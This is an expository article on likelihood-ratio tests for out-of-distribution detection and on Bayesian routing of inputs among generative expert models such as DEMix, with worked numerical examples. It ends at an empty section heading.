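# Likelihood-ratio tests for out-of-distribution detection with mixtures of generative models, and their known limits

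## Comparing how well two models explain an input

Out-of-distribution detection means deciding whether an input comes from the distribution that produced a machine-learning system's training data. A network trained to read chest X-rays will return a diagnosis even for a photograph of a dog, and a detector is meant to reject such inputs before they reach the network. Some detectors use generative models, which learn how inputs are distributed and can assign a probability to a new one. The ratio of the probabilities that two such models assign to the same input shows which model explains it better. With several models, each trained on its own source of data, these ratios can identify the one that fits an input best. Deciding that an input fits none of them is harder, and the most obvious method, rejecting inputs with a low probability, often fails on images.

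### How a generative model scores an input

Many models that generate text or pictures can also compute the likelihood p(x) of a given input x. This is the probability (for discrete data such as text) or probability density (for continuous data) that the trained model assigns to x. Statisticians often reserve the word "likelihood" for a function of a model's parameters with the data held fixed, but in work on out-of-distribution detection the trained model stays fixed and the input varies.

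How the number comes about depends on the kind of model. An autoregressive model breaks the input into a sequence, of words or pixels for instance, and predicts each element from the ones before it. The product of the predictions is the exact probability of the whole:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

If a language model assigns the words of a three-word sentence probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2, each given the preceding words, the sentence's likelihood is their product, 0.01.

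A normalizing flow is an invertible function f that maps each input x to a point f(x) in a space of the same dimension, where the points follow a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian. Its log-likelihood can also be computed exactly, as the log-density of f(x) under that distribution plus log |det ∂f/∂x|, which corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes space around x.

Variational autoencoders give up exactness. Such a model generates x from a hidden code z, so p(x) is an integral over every code that might have produced x, and nobody can compute that integral for a large network. A second network, q(z | x), proposes plausible codes and thereby yields a lower bound:

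log p(x) ≥ E_q[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) is the log-likelihood ratio between two distributions, averaged over draws from the first. It is never negative. The gap between the bound and the true value varies from input to input, so two inputs can rank differently by the bound than by the true value.

Diffusion models learn to reverse a fixed procedure that adds noise to data step by step. They also give a lower bound on the log-likelihood, made up largely of the error in predicting the added noise. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) replaces the random noising process with a deterministic differential equation, the probability-flow ODE, that carries x to a point of Gaussian noise. Adding up the expansion and contraction of volume along the path gives the log-likelihood,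 much as in a normalizing flow. The result is exact in theory for the flow that the network defines, but computing it needs a numerical solver and a randomised estimate of the volume term. Whether a method gives the likelihood or only a lower bound matters when comparing two models, because the difference between two lower bounds does not bound the log-likelihood ratio.

Likelihoods of large inputs are tiny, so practitioners use the log-likelihood. For example, the natural logarithm of a likelihood of 0.01 is about −4.6. For images, the usual unit is bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of input values. Lower scores mean the image is more likely. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so a score of 3 bits per dimension corresponds to a probability of 2 to the power −9,216. Small differences in bits per dimension can correspond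 to very large likelihood ratios. If the image scores 3.0 under one model and 3.1 under another, the log-likelihood ratio, which is the difference between the two log-likelihoods, is about 307 bits in favour of the first model. The image is therefore roughly 2³⁰⁷ times as probable under the first model.

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the distribution that produced the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. For example, a photograph of a house number is OOD for a model trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Where two distributions overlap, the same input could have come from either, so no detector can be right every time.

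The usual measure of a detector is its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that it ranks a random OOD input as stranger than a random in-distribution one. Suppose two in-distribution inputs receive strangeness scores of 1 and 3, and two OOD inputs receive 2 and 4. Three of the four in-distribution/OOD pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a lower value means the detector tends to rank OOD inputs as less strange than in-distribution ones.

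### The Neyman-Pearson lemma

Suppose that an input comes from one of two known distributions, p_in or p_out. A rule for flagging inputs as OOD can go wrong in two ways: it can raise a false alarm on an input from p_in, or miss an input from p_out. Flagging more inputs trades the second error for the first. In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), Neyman and Pearson showed how to make that trade as cheaply as possible. Take the likelihood ratio

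r(x) = p_out(x) / p_in(x)

and flag x when r(x) exceeds a threshold. Among all tests with the same false-alarm rate, this one misses the fewest OOD inputs.

Flagging an input x adds false alarms in proportion to p_in(x) and detections in proportion to p_out(x). To get the most detections within a fixed limit on false alarms, the rule should first flag the inputs that add the most detections per false alarm, which are those with the highest r(x). A made-up example with only four possible inputs illustrates this.

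| Input | p_in | p_out | Ratio r |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.70 | 3.5 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |

If the false-alarm rate can be at most 20 percent, flagging B reaches that limit and catches 70 percent of the OOD inputs. Flagging C and D together also reaches the limit but catches only 20 percent, even though C and D are each rarer than B under p_in.

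The lemma holds at every false-alarm rate, so the ratio also attains the highest possible AUROC, as Zhang and Wischik (2022) point out in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so replacing r with its logarithm or any other strictly increasing function of r doesn't change it.

The guarantee has two conditions. First, the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Neyman-Pearson lemma* states the result for a simple hypothesis against a simple alternative, meaning that each hypothesis completely specifies one distribution. "The input comes from something other than the training distribution" is not a simple hypothesis, because it doesn't specify which other distribution. Second, the lemma concerns the true densities. If a trained network approximates either of them, the resulting ratio may still be a good test, but the lemma's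 guarantee no longer applies.

### The same ordering from Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule leads to the same ratio. Let α be the share of inputs that come from p_out. The posterior probability that a particular x is one of them is

P(out | x) = α p_out(x) / (α p_out(x) + (1 − α) p_in(x)) = 1 / (1 + (1 − α) / (α r(x)))

and this rises whenever r(x) rises. Sorting inputs by the ratio therefore sorts them by posterior probability, whatever α is, as long as it lies strictly between 0 and 1. The prior affects how alarmed one should be. In the four-input world, B has a 78 percent chance of being OOD if half of all inputs are, and about 3 percent if only one in a hundred is. It is the most suspicious input in both cases.

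In practice, the threshold can absorb the prior, as in *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis, 2025), a paper on detecting unknown objects in driving scenes. The paper also uses Bayes' rule in reverse, to get the likelihood ratio from a classifier. If the classifier learns to tell two sources apart from equal numbers of examples, its odds, P(out | x) / P(in | x), estimate this ratio without a model of either density.

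A worked case with two bell curves makes the role of the prior easy to see. Bishop (1995), in *Neural Networks*, took two Gaussian sources with means μ₁ and μ₂ and the same variance σ², and showed that the posterior probability of the first is 1 / (1 + exp(−a)), where a = wx + w₀ and

w = (μ₁ − μ₂) / σ²

w₀ = −(μ₁² − μ₂²) / (2σ²) + ln(P₁ / P₂)

The quantity a is the log-likelihood ratio plus the log of the prior ratio P₁/P₂. The priors appear only in w₀, so changing them moves the boundary between the sources but does not change the slope. With means of 2 and 0, a variance of 1 and equal priors, the boundary is at x = 1. If only one input in a hundred comes from the source with mean 2, the boundary moves to about 3.3.

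In the same example, x = 50 gives a log-likelihood ratio of 98 and a posterior probability of practically 1 for the source centred on 2, even though x lies 48 standard deviations from that source's mean. The calculation assumes that one of the two sources produced the input, and a ratio between them, however large, is not evidence for that assumption. The same is true when choosing among more than two models.

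### Bishop's density threshold

An older proposal seems to do without a second distribution. In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, Bishop (1994) addressed the difficulty of demonstrating that neural networks in industry would stay reliable in routine use. He identified inputs unlike the training data as an important potential source of error, and measured an input's novelty by its density under a model of the training data. He tried this on a system for monitoring the flow of oil in pipelines that carry several fluids at once. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) gives the modern form of the rule, which accepts x if its density exceeds a threshold λ and flags it otherwise. If λ is set, for example, so that the accepted region holds 95 percent of the probability, the rule by construction raises a false alarm on 5 percent of in-distribution inputs.

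There is an alternative hypothesis here all the same. Bishop treated the matter as a choice between two distributions and, as Zhang and Wischik recount, suggested a constant for the second. Put p_out(x) = c into the likelihood ratio and it becomes

r(x) = c / p_in(x)

so that r(x) > τ holds exactly when p_in(x) < c / τ. A density threshold of λ is thus a likelihood-ratio test against a uniform distribution, with λ = c / τ. In the four-input world a uniform alternative gives each input a probability of 0.25, and the order of suspicion becomes D, C, B, A, from the rarest to the most common. Flagging C and D now catches half of the OOD inputs, while flagging B at the same cost catches a quarter.

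Järve and colleagues work out when a density threshold attains the best possible AUROC. It does so if the OOD density is constant wherever p_in is positive. More generally, the likelihood ratio must be a function of p_in(x) alone and must fall as p_in(x) rises. A uniform OOD density is the simplest one that qualifies. If p_in is a Gaussian, any wider Gaussian with the same centre also qualifies, because the ratio then grows steadily with distance from the centre. A narrower Gaussian with the same centre completely reverses the ranking.

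Each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image can take 256 levels, so the uniform alternative assigns exactly 8 bits per dimension to every such image. A typical draw from it looks like television static. If p_in is exact, Bishop's rule is the best possible test for detecting static. The equivalence doesn't guarantee that the rule is also best for detecting photographs of house numbers, which are nothing like uniform draws.

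Uniformity also depends on the coordinates used to represent the input. Järve and colleagues plot a case in which a simple monotone transformation reverses which of two points has the higher density. A ratio of two densities avoids this problem because an invertible change of coordinates multiplies both by the same factor. Anyone who thresholds a density is therefore assuming that OOD inputs are spread evenly in the coordinates in use. According to *FLatS* (2023), most detectors that measure the distance from an input to the training data amount to density estimates and rely on the same assumption of uniformity.

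### A different test with the same name

Statistics textbooks present a different form of the likelihood-ratio test. It fits the free parameters of two nested models, where the smaller is a special case of the larger, to a whole sample and then compares the models on that sample. The test is useful because of a theorem that Wilks (1938) published in *The Large-Sample Distribution of the Likelihood Ratio for Testing Composite Hypotheses*. Let λ be the maximised likelihood of the smaller model divided by that of the larger. Hogg (1956), in *On the Distribution of the Likelihood Ratio*, summarises the theorem: under certain regularity conditions, −2 ln λ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution when the smaller model is true, with one degree of freedom for each extra parameter in the larger model.

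Suppose a coin lands heads 60 times in 100 tosses. The smaller model fixes the chance of heads at 0.5, while the larger one leaves it free, and the best fit is 0.6. The likelihood-ratio statistic is 4.03, just above 3.84, the 5 percent critical value for one degree of freedom. The statistician therefore rejects the hypothesis that the coin is fair, without tossing a known fair coin for comparison.

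None of this carries over to a comparison of two generative models on one input. Training fixes the models' parameters, and nobody refits them to the new input. Two networks trained on different data are generally not special cases of each other, and a single image is a sample of one, however many pixels it has. Without a chi-squared table to supply the threshold, an engineer has to score held-out in-distribution inputs and choose a cut-off with a tolerable false-alarm rate. This controls false alarms but does not measure how many out-of-distribution inputs are missed, which depends on p_out.

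### Estimated densities and an unknown alternative

In applications, neither density is known. A network trained on a finite sample approximates p_in, sometimes through a bound on the density. Approximating p_out is harder because there is usually no sample from it. For the driving scenes that Hölle and colleagues study, p_out would have to cover every kind of object missing from the training data, and they use artificially inserted objects as a substitute. Other researchers train a second model to approximate p_out, or construct one by other means.

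*Outlier detection with partial information* (D'Alimonte and Cornford, 2007) shows how a test can go wrong when it leaves out the alternative model, and describes a special case in which the alternative can be inferred from the data. The paper assumes that the density of a "background" process is known, that a second process of unknown shape contaminates it in an unknown proportion, and that a batch of unlabelled observations is available. Its method finds the largest part of the batch that could plausibly have come from the background, then assigns an observation to the background if that process accounts for at least half of the total density at that point. On synthetic data, the paper compares this method with a standard novelty test, which fits a Gaussian to the known process and rejects improbable values, and judges both against the classification that the true densities would give.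 When the two processes were far apart, both methods estimated the background's share accurately. As the processes moved closer together, the standard test attributed too much of the batch to the background, because an observation can be probable under the background and still come from the other process. The new method's estimate was wrong only when the processes were very close.

That remedy needs a batch, and D'Alimonte and Cornford developed it for a single measured variable. A detector that judges each image as it arrives has no batch from which to infer the other process, so its designer must assume what p_out is.

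## Routing an input to the best-fitting model

Routing means sending a new input to whichever of several models fits it best, or weighting several models by how well they fit it. For example, an engineer might have one language model trained on news articles, another on court opinions and a third on medical papers. Models that each specialise in one source are known as experts. Detecting unfamiliar inputs requires a guess about what the alternative to the training data looks like, but routing doesn't, because each candidate source has its own trained model.

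### From likelihoods to posterior weights

Let p_k(x) be the likelihood that expert k assigns to the input x. Let π_k be the expert's prior weight, the share of inputs expected from source k before anyone looks at x. The prior weights of all K experts add up to 1. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior weight of expert k, which is the probability that source k produced x, assuming that one of the K sources did:

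w_k(x) = π_k p_k(x) / (π₁ p₁(x) + … + π_K p_K(x))

There are several ways to set the prior weights. *A Neural Dirichlet Process Mixture Model for Task-Free Continual Learning* (Lee, Ha and colleagues, 2020) uses each source's share of the training examples. Equal weights suit the image benchmarks in *Class-Incremental Learning with Generative Classifiers* (van de Ven, Li and Tolias, 2021), where all classes have about the same number of images. An engineer who has a sample of future inputs can also estimate the weights from it, which is one of three options that *DEMIX Layers* (Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) tests on text.

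A computer cannot apply the formula directly to images. The likelihood of a small colour image is often around 2 to the power −9,000, and the smallest positive number in the standard 64-bit format is about 2 to the power −1,074. The calculation therefore uses logarithms:

1. Compute log p_k(x) under every expert.
2. Add log π_k to get a score for each expert.
3. Subtract the largest score from all the scores, exponentiate the results and divide each by their sum.

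For example, a mixture might have two experts with equal prior weights. Expert A is the Gaussian N(0, 1), with mean 0 and variance 1, and expert B is N(6, 1). At x = 2, the log-likelihoods are −2.92 under A and −8.92 under B, in nats, the units of the natural logarithm. Each prior weight adds ln 0.5, or −0.69, so the scores are −3.61 and −9.61. Subtracting the larger score from both leaves 0 and −6, and exponentiating gives 1 and 0.0025. Expert A's posterior weight is 1 / 1.0025, or about 0.998.

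Only the difference of 6 nats affected the outcome. The same is true with any number of experts, as dividing the top and bottom of the formula by π_k p_k(x) shows:

w_k(x) = 1 / (1 + Σ_{j≠k} (π_j / π_k) · exp(−L_kj(x))), where L_kj(x) = log p_k(x) − log p_j(x)

L_kj is the log-likelihood ratio of expert k to expert j. The posterior weights, and any choice based on them, depend on x only through these ratios. Expert k has the largest weight exactly when L_kj exceeds log(π_j / π_k) for every other expert j. With two experts, this is the test in the Neyman-Pearson lemma, with a threshold set by the priors. Adding the same amount to every expert's log-likelihood leaves the weights unchanged, so they do not indicate whether the experts fit x well or badly.

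Pairwise ratios also make it easy to add an expert, because a new expert adds one term to the sum and doesn't change the ratios between the existing ones. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) notes that, for this reason, a likelihood-based classifier can learn each class independently. A single network trained to pick the expert has to learn from all the sources, and Lee and colleagues point out that when the sources arrive one after another, it tends to forget the earlier ones.

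At x = 2, a prior weight of 0.01 for expert A would lower its posterior weight from 0.998 to 0.80. For images, the same prior would rarely change the decision, because the log-likelihoods of different models can differ by thousands of nats on 32 by 32 pixel images (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015, *A note on the evaluation of generative models*).

### Choosing one expert or averaging several

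If the likelihoods and priors are exact, choosing the expert with the largest posterior weight gives the lowest possible chance of picking the wrong source. But the goal is often a prediction y, such as a label or the next word, and knowing the source is only a means to it. The mixture's own prediction is a weighted average:

p(y | x) = Σ_k w_k(x) · p_k(y | x)

Averaging assigns y a log-probability at most −log w_k below that of expert k alone, because the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms. In the Gaussian example, the average is at most 0.0025 nats below A alone. If two experts each have a weight of 0.5, it is at most 0.69 nats below the better of them. Choosing one expert has no such limit, because the chosen expert may give the correct answer a probability close to zero.

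Gururangan and colleagues favour averaging for text that may belong to several domains or to none of them. Picking one expert saves little computation in scoring, because the router must first compute a likelihood under every expert. It does save computation if each expert has its own classifier, because only the chosen expert's classifier has to run.

### Why the true source wins on average

Suppose the experts are exact, so that p_k is the true distribution of source k, and suppose x comes from source 1. The log-likelihood ratio between expert 1 and some rival, expert 2, then has the average

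E_{p₁}[log(p₁(x) / p₂(x))] = KL(p₁ ‖ p₂)

This is simply the definition of the KL divergence. To see that it cannot be negative, use the fact that log t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, and set t = p₂(x) / p₁(x):

−KL(p₁ ‖ p₂) = E_{p₁}[log(p₂(x) / p₁(x))] ≤ E_{p₁}[p₂(x) / p₁(x)] − 1 ≤ 0

The last step holds because E_{p₁}[p₂(x) / p₁(x)] is the total probability that p₂ places on inputs possible under p₁, which is at most 1. The KL divergence is zero only if the two distributions are the same. Since the argument applies to every other expert, the true source has the highest average log-likelihood. In the Gaussian example, the log ratio in favour of A is 18 − 6x. Inputs from A's source have a mean of 0, so the average log ratio is 18 nats.

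The average log ratio can be positive even when many inputs go to the wrong expert. When A's mean is 0 and B's is 6, only the 0.13 percent of A's inputs above 3 go to B. If B's mean were 1, the average log ratio would still be positive, at 0.5 nats, but 31 percent of A's inputs would go to B.

A router can send most inputs from a source to the wrong expert. For example, urn A holds 90 percent white balls and 10 percent black, urn B holds 99 percent white and 1 percent black, and a ball is equally likely to come from either urn. A white ball is slightly more probable under B, so the router assigns it to B, which misroutes 90 percent of the balls from A. Yet for balls drawn from A, the log ratio favours A by about 0.14 nats on average, because a white ball lowers it by only 0.10 nats while a black ball raises it by 2.30.

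### Adding up evidence from several inputs

If several inputs come independently from one source, their likelihoods multiply and their log-likelihood ratios add. The expected total after n inputs is n times the KL divergence, while its standard deviation grows only with the square root of n. The expected total therefore outgrows the random variation for any nonzero divergence, however small.

In the urn example, suppose someone draws 100 balls from one urn, returning each ball before drawing the next. The total favours A if at least four balls are black. This rule misclassifies 0.8 percent of batches from A and 1.8 percent of batches from B. When balls are classified one at a time, 90 percent of those from A are misclassified.

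Both assumptions matter. Twenty-five copies of one photograph would multiply its log ratio by 25 without adding evidence, and near-duplicates, such as successive frames of a video, would also inflate the total. Autoregressive models avoid this problem within a single text because they predict each word from the words before it, which accounts for the dependence between them.

If the source changes partway through a stream of inputs, a router that adds up all past evidence would be slow to adjust. One prior that Gururangan and colleagues tried is a moving average of earlier posterior weights, in which each block of text counts 0.3 times as much as the next. They found the weights noisier early on, and used 100 blocks, or 102,400 tokens, to get a stable estimate for a fixed prior.

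### What makes two scores comparable

The log-likelihood differences that decide a route are small compared with the log-likelihoods themselves. An image that scores 3 bits per dimension has a log-likelihood of about −6,400 nats. With ten experts and equal priors, a lead of about 14 nats over every rival gives the leading expert a posterior weight of 99.999 percent. A discrepancy of a quarter of a percent in how two experts compute their log-likelihoods could therefore overturn a confident decision. Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) make a similar point about classes in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, where they note that the gap between the right class and the wrong one is negligible compared with the likelihood of the image.

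The experts must therefore score the same representation of the input. If one expert works with pixel values from 0 to 255 and another divides them by 256 first, the second expert's density is higher by a factor of 256 per value because of the change of variables. For a 32×32 colour image, this adds 24,576 bits to its log-density. This constant is known and easy to subtract, but no such correction exists if one expert receives a shrunken or black-and-white copy, because it is then scoring a different object.

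#### Discrete and continuous models

Pixel values in digital images are whole numbers, and some models assign them probabilities while others assign densities. *Learning Discrete Distributions by Dequantization* (2020) warns that a density does not necessarily approximate a probability. A continuous model trained directly on whole numbers can reach arbitrarily high likelihoods by placing ever narrower spikes of density on them.

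The usual remedy is dequantisation, which adds random noise between 0 and 1 to every pixel value. Theis and colleagues show how this connects a continuous model q to a discrete one. Define Q(x) as the integral of q(x + u) over all possible noise vectors u, which gives the probability that q places in the small cube around x. The average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average, so

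E_u[log q(x + u)] ≤ log Q(x)

The score on noisy data is therefore a lower bound on a log-probability, and the bound is exact only if q is constant within the cube. Suppose the density for a single pixel value is 1.8 over half of the unit interval and 0.2 over the other half. The total probability over the interval is 1, so its logarithm is 0, but the average log-density is −0.51 nats. If every value in a small colour image had this density, the bound would be about 1,570 nats below the log-probability.

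*Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2021) observes that this gap puts continuous models at a disadvantage against models that fit discrete data directly. A router that compares a normalizing flow with an autoregressive model would tend to favour the autoregressive one. The gap can also differ between two continuous experts, for instance if one uses uniform noise and the other learns its noise distribution, as in *Flow++* (2019). *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) describes a further mismatch in diffusion models, which train on Gaussian noise around each data point but receive uniform noise at evaluation, which worsens their likelihoods.

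#### Tokenisers and length

Language models split text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single bytes. Loss per token is not comparable between models that split the text differently, because each model divides its total loss by a different number of tokens. Researchers often use bits per byte instead, because the number of bytes is the same for every model. *TokEval* (2026), a suite for evaluating tokenisers, computes this by converting the total negative log-likelihood to bits and dividing by the number of bytes in the original text.

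*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) disputes the common claim that bits per byte is independent of the tokeniser. The paper considers untrained models that give every token in their vocabulary the same probability. For example, a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each four bytes long on average, uses 15.6 bits per token, or 3.9 bits per byte, while a model with a vocabulary of the 256 possible bytes uses 8 bits per byte. On a 100-byte text, a router would select the token model by a margin of about 410 bits, although neither model has been trained on any source.

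Most tokenisers can represent a given string as more than one sequence of tokens, and the string's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all these sequences. Scoring only the standard sequence gives a lower bound on this probability. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024) shows that a tokenised model can be converted into a statistically equivalent model over bytes, which removes this problem.

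The conversion has to be applied to every expert, because converting only some of them can change which one scores best. In *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024), Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.76 bits per byte on the standard token sequence and about 0.64 after conversion, where lower is better. The larger Meta-Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.66 before conversion and 0.53 after. The larger model does better when both use the same method, but converting only the smaller one would put it ahead, at about 0.64 against 0.66.

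All experts must also score the same stretch of input. If a document is too long for one expert and it scores only part of the text, its total omits the bits for the rest. Dividing that total by the length of the whole document would make the expert's bits per byte misleadingly low, an error that *TokEval* explicitly guards against.

Even dividing every total by the same length changes the posterior weights. Suppose a small colour image scores 3.0 bits per dimension under one expert and 3.1 under another. The totals differ by 307 bits, so with equal priors the first expert's posterior weight is almost 1. If the router put the per-dimension scores into Bayes' rule, that weight would be only 0.52. The first expert would still win, but a larger prior on the second could reverse the result.

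#### Bounds of similar tightness

Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, start from an exact expression for how far a variational autoencoder's lower bound falls short of the log-likelihood:

log p(x) = bound(x) + KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z | x))

Here q(z | x) is the distribution of hidden codes that the second network, the encoder, proposes for x, and p(z | x) is the correct distribution. If expert 1's gap is larger than expert 2's, comparing the bounds understates the log ratio of expert 1 to expert 2 by the difference between the gaps. When expert 1 fits x better but the true log ratio is smaller than that difference, the comparison favors expert 2.

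Cremer and colleagues measured differences of this size. They trained two autoencoders on a reduced-precision version of CIFAR-10, one with an encoder restricted to simple Gaussians and one with an encoder that could produce more flexible distributions. The figures are averages over 100 training images, in nats.

| Encoder | Estimated log p(x) | Lower bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Gaussian | −816.9 | −869.1 | 52.2 |
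| Flexible | −820.6 | −864.3 | 43.7 |

The model with the simple encoder scores 3.7 nats higher than the other model on estimated log-likelihood, but 4.8 nats lower on the lower bounds. For an input with these scores and equal prior weights, its posterior weight would be about 0.98 using the estimates and 0.01 using the bounds. Both models learned from the same data, so this was not a routing experiment. The estimates are also lower bounds, though much tighter ones. On simulated data, the estimation method came within 1 nat of an upper bound.

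Most of the gap between the bound and the log-likelihood arose because the encoder failed to find the best code distribution for each image, even within the family it could use. *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference* (2022) found that overfitting in variational autoencoders comes mainly from the encoder, so a bound that is tight on training images may be looser on new ones. In a router, each encoder also receives inputs from the other experts' sources, which it was not trained on. A looser bound on those inputs would lower the wrong expert's score and help the router by accident, but the wrong expert's bound is not guaranteed to be the looser one.

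Importance sampling can reduce the gap. It draws S codes from the encoder and averages p(x | z) p(z) / q(z | x) over them, which approaches the true likelihood as S grows. Van de Ven and colleagues trained one autoencoder per class and assigned each test image to the class with the highest estimated likelihood. Increasing S from 1 to 10,000 raised accuracy from 50.9 to 56.0 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 61.0 to 70.8 percent on CORe50, a set of video frames of everyday objects. Ten samples gave most of the gain. Some of the improvement probably came from less noise in the scores rather than a smaller gap, since a single-sample estimate is very noisy.

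### How a badly fitted expert distorts routing

Even perfectly comparable scores lead to wrong choices if an expert fits its source poorly. If we replace expert B with a broader Gaussian, N(6, 25), where 25 is the variance, and keep A as N(0, 1), the input x = −4 is 4 units (four standard deviations) from A's mean and 10 units (two standard deviations) from B's. Its log-likelihood is −8.92 under A and −4.53 under B, even after B's penalty of ln 5 for spreading probability more widely. The input therefore goes to B, whose log-likelihood is about 4.4 nats higher.

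This decision is correct if B's source really has a variance of 25, because such a source produces values near −4 far more often than A's source does. But suppose the true variance is 1 and expert B is too broad because it was poorly trained. The correct log ratio at −4 would then be 42 nats in favour of A. With this overly broad expert, only inputs between about −2.5 and 2.0 go to A. Even x = 2, which went to A with a weight of 0.998 when B had the right variance, narrowly goes to B. The share of A's inputs that go to the wrong expert rises from 0.13 percent to about 3 percent. Almost all of B's own inputs still go to B, so a test that used only those inputs would not reveal the problem.

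An expert that is too narrow instead loses inputs from its own source. If B's source is N(6, 1) but the trained expert has a standard deviation of only 0.2, inputs below about 4.9 or above about 7.6 go to A. These make up 21 percent of the inputs from B's source. Some are at 8, which is farther from A's mean than B's mean is.

The argument from the KL divergence changes accordingly. If q₁ and q₂ are the trained experts and p is the true distribution of the source, the average log ratio is

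E_p[log(q₁(x) / q₂(x))] = KL(p ‖ q₂) − KL(p ‖ q₁)

On average, the router therefore favours the expert closest to the source in KL divergence, which may not be the expert trained on that source. In the example with the overly broad B, A's average log-likelihood lead over B on A's own inputs falls from 18 nats to 1.8.

Maximum-likelihood training is likely to make a model too broad. Theis and colleagues explain that this training heavily penalises a model for giving any training example a tiny probability, so a model that cannot fit the data closely will place a lot of probability in regions without data.

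A better average likelihood does not necessarily mean better routing. Knowing which of ten equally common classes an image belongs to saves at most 3.3 bits, out of roughly 10,000 for a small colour image, so getting the class right barely improves the likelihood that the model is trained to maximise. Fetaya and colleagues trained a flow with a separate Gaussian for each CIFAR-10 class. It scored 3.47 bits per dimension and chose the right class for 56.8 percent of images. Adding a classification loss raised the accuracy to 83.2 percent but worsened the likelihood to 3.54 bits per dimension.

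They also prove that an expert can be almost perfect as measured by KL divergence and still misroute a whole region. In their example, the data of one class lie mostly in a thin shell around a ball, with a small share inside the ball. The model for that class spreads its probability evenly over both. In high dimensions, nearly all the volume is in the shell, so the model leaves almost no probability inside the ball. With 3,072 dimensions, a ball of radius 1 and a shell of thickness 0.01, the inside receives about 5 parts in 10¹⁴. Suppose the true share is one in a thousand, and a second class has one in a million of its inputs spread evenly inside the ball. Suppose also that the second class's model is perfect. An input inside the ball is then a thousand times as likely to come from the first class, but the second model gives it a likelihood about 20 million times higher, so the router picks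 the second. The faulty model's KL divergence from the truth is only about 0.02 nats, because so few inputs fall in the region where it is wrong.

Engineers can look for such faults by routing held-out inputs from every source and counting how many each expert receives. If one expert receives too many, lowering its prior weight compensates partly, but this shifts every log ratio by the same amount and cannot correct the shape of a density. In the example with the overly broad B, prior odds of 100 to 1 in favour of A would return x = −4 to A, but an input at −5 would still go to B by a margin of 3.9 nats.

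## Routing systems for text and images

Most recent research on routing uses a trained predictor to choose between general-purpose language models that differ in size and price. Earlier systems chose among specialists, and some used the specialists' own likelihoods to do so. One example is DEMix, a language model that Gururangan and colleagues built in 2021 with one expert for each of eight kinds of text.

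### DEMix: one expert per text domain

The eight domains are newswire sentences, computer-science papers, US court opinions, medical papers, web pages, news articles, Reddit comments and Amazon reviews. A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, alternates attention layers, which pass information between tokens, with feedforward layers, which process each token separately. DEMix has eight versions of every feedforward layer, one per domain, and the experts share the rest of the model. During training, DEMix uses the version that matches each document's domain label.

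New text may arrive without a domain label, or may mix several domains. Before predicting each token, DEMix therefore uses Bayes' rule to weight the domains, combining a prior over them with each expert's likelihood for the text so far. It uses these weights to mix the outputs of the eight feedforward versions inside the network. This differs slightly from averaging the experts' predictions. Because later layers transform the mixed outputs, the limit on how far an average prediction can fall below a single expert's doesn't apply.

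Training takes no more compute than for an ordinary model, since each document passes through only one expert. Prediction takes more because Bayes' rule requires the likelihood of the text under all eight experts. The experts also take up memory. The largest DEMix model uses as much compute as a 1.3-billion-parameter network when it runs one expert, but has 7.0 billion parameters in total.

#### The choice of prior

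Gururangan and colleagues compared equal, moving-average and sample-based priors by perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token. A perplexity of 17 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 17 equally likely tokens. The table gives averages over eight domains absent from training, including tweets, computer code, commercial contracts and research papers on COVID-19. The column headings give the number of parameters with one expert active.

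| Method | 125M | 350M | 760M | 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, equal data per domain | 25.3 | 19.6 | 18.3 | 17.1 |
| Best single expert for each domain | 28.8 | 23.8 | 21.8 | 21.1 |
| Plain average of the experts | 27.2 | 22.4 | 21.5 | 20.1 |
| Bayes weights, equal prior | 24.5 | 20.5 | 19.6 | 18.7 |
| Bayes weights, moving-average prior | 21.9 | 18.7 | 17.6 | 17.1 |
| Bayes weights, prior from a sample | 21.4 | 18.3 | 17.4 | 17.0 |

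Weighting the experts works much better than using even the best single expert for the whole domain. The prior also matters more than it would for images. DEMix processes text in blocks of 1,024 tokens, and at the start of each block there is no preceding text from which to calculate the weights, so they equal the prior. With a uniform prior, DEMix outperforms the ordinary model only at the smallest model size.

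The best version's advantage shrinks from 3.9 points of perplexity at the smallest size to 0.1 at the largest. That version also estimates its prior from a sample of text from each target domain, and the ordinary model does not use this sample. On the eight familiar domains, the same method lowers average perplexity from 19.9 to 17.8 at the smallest size and from 13.6 to 13.4 at the largest. An ordinary model that receives the domain's name as an extra token also reaches 13.4 at the largest size.

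### Expert Gate: reconstruction error instead of likelihood

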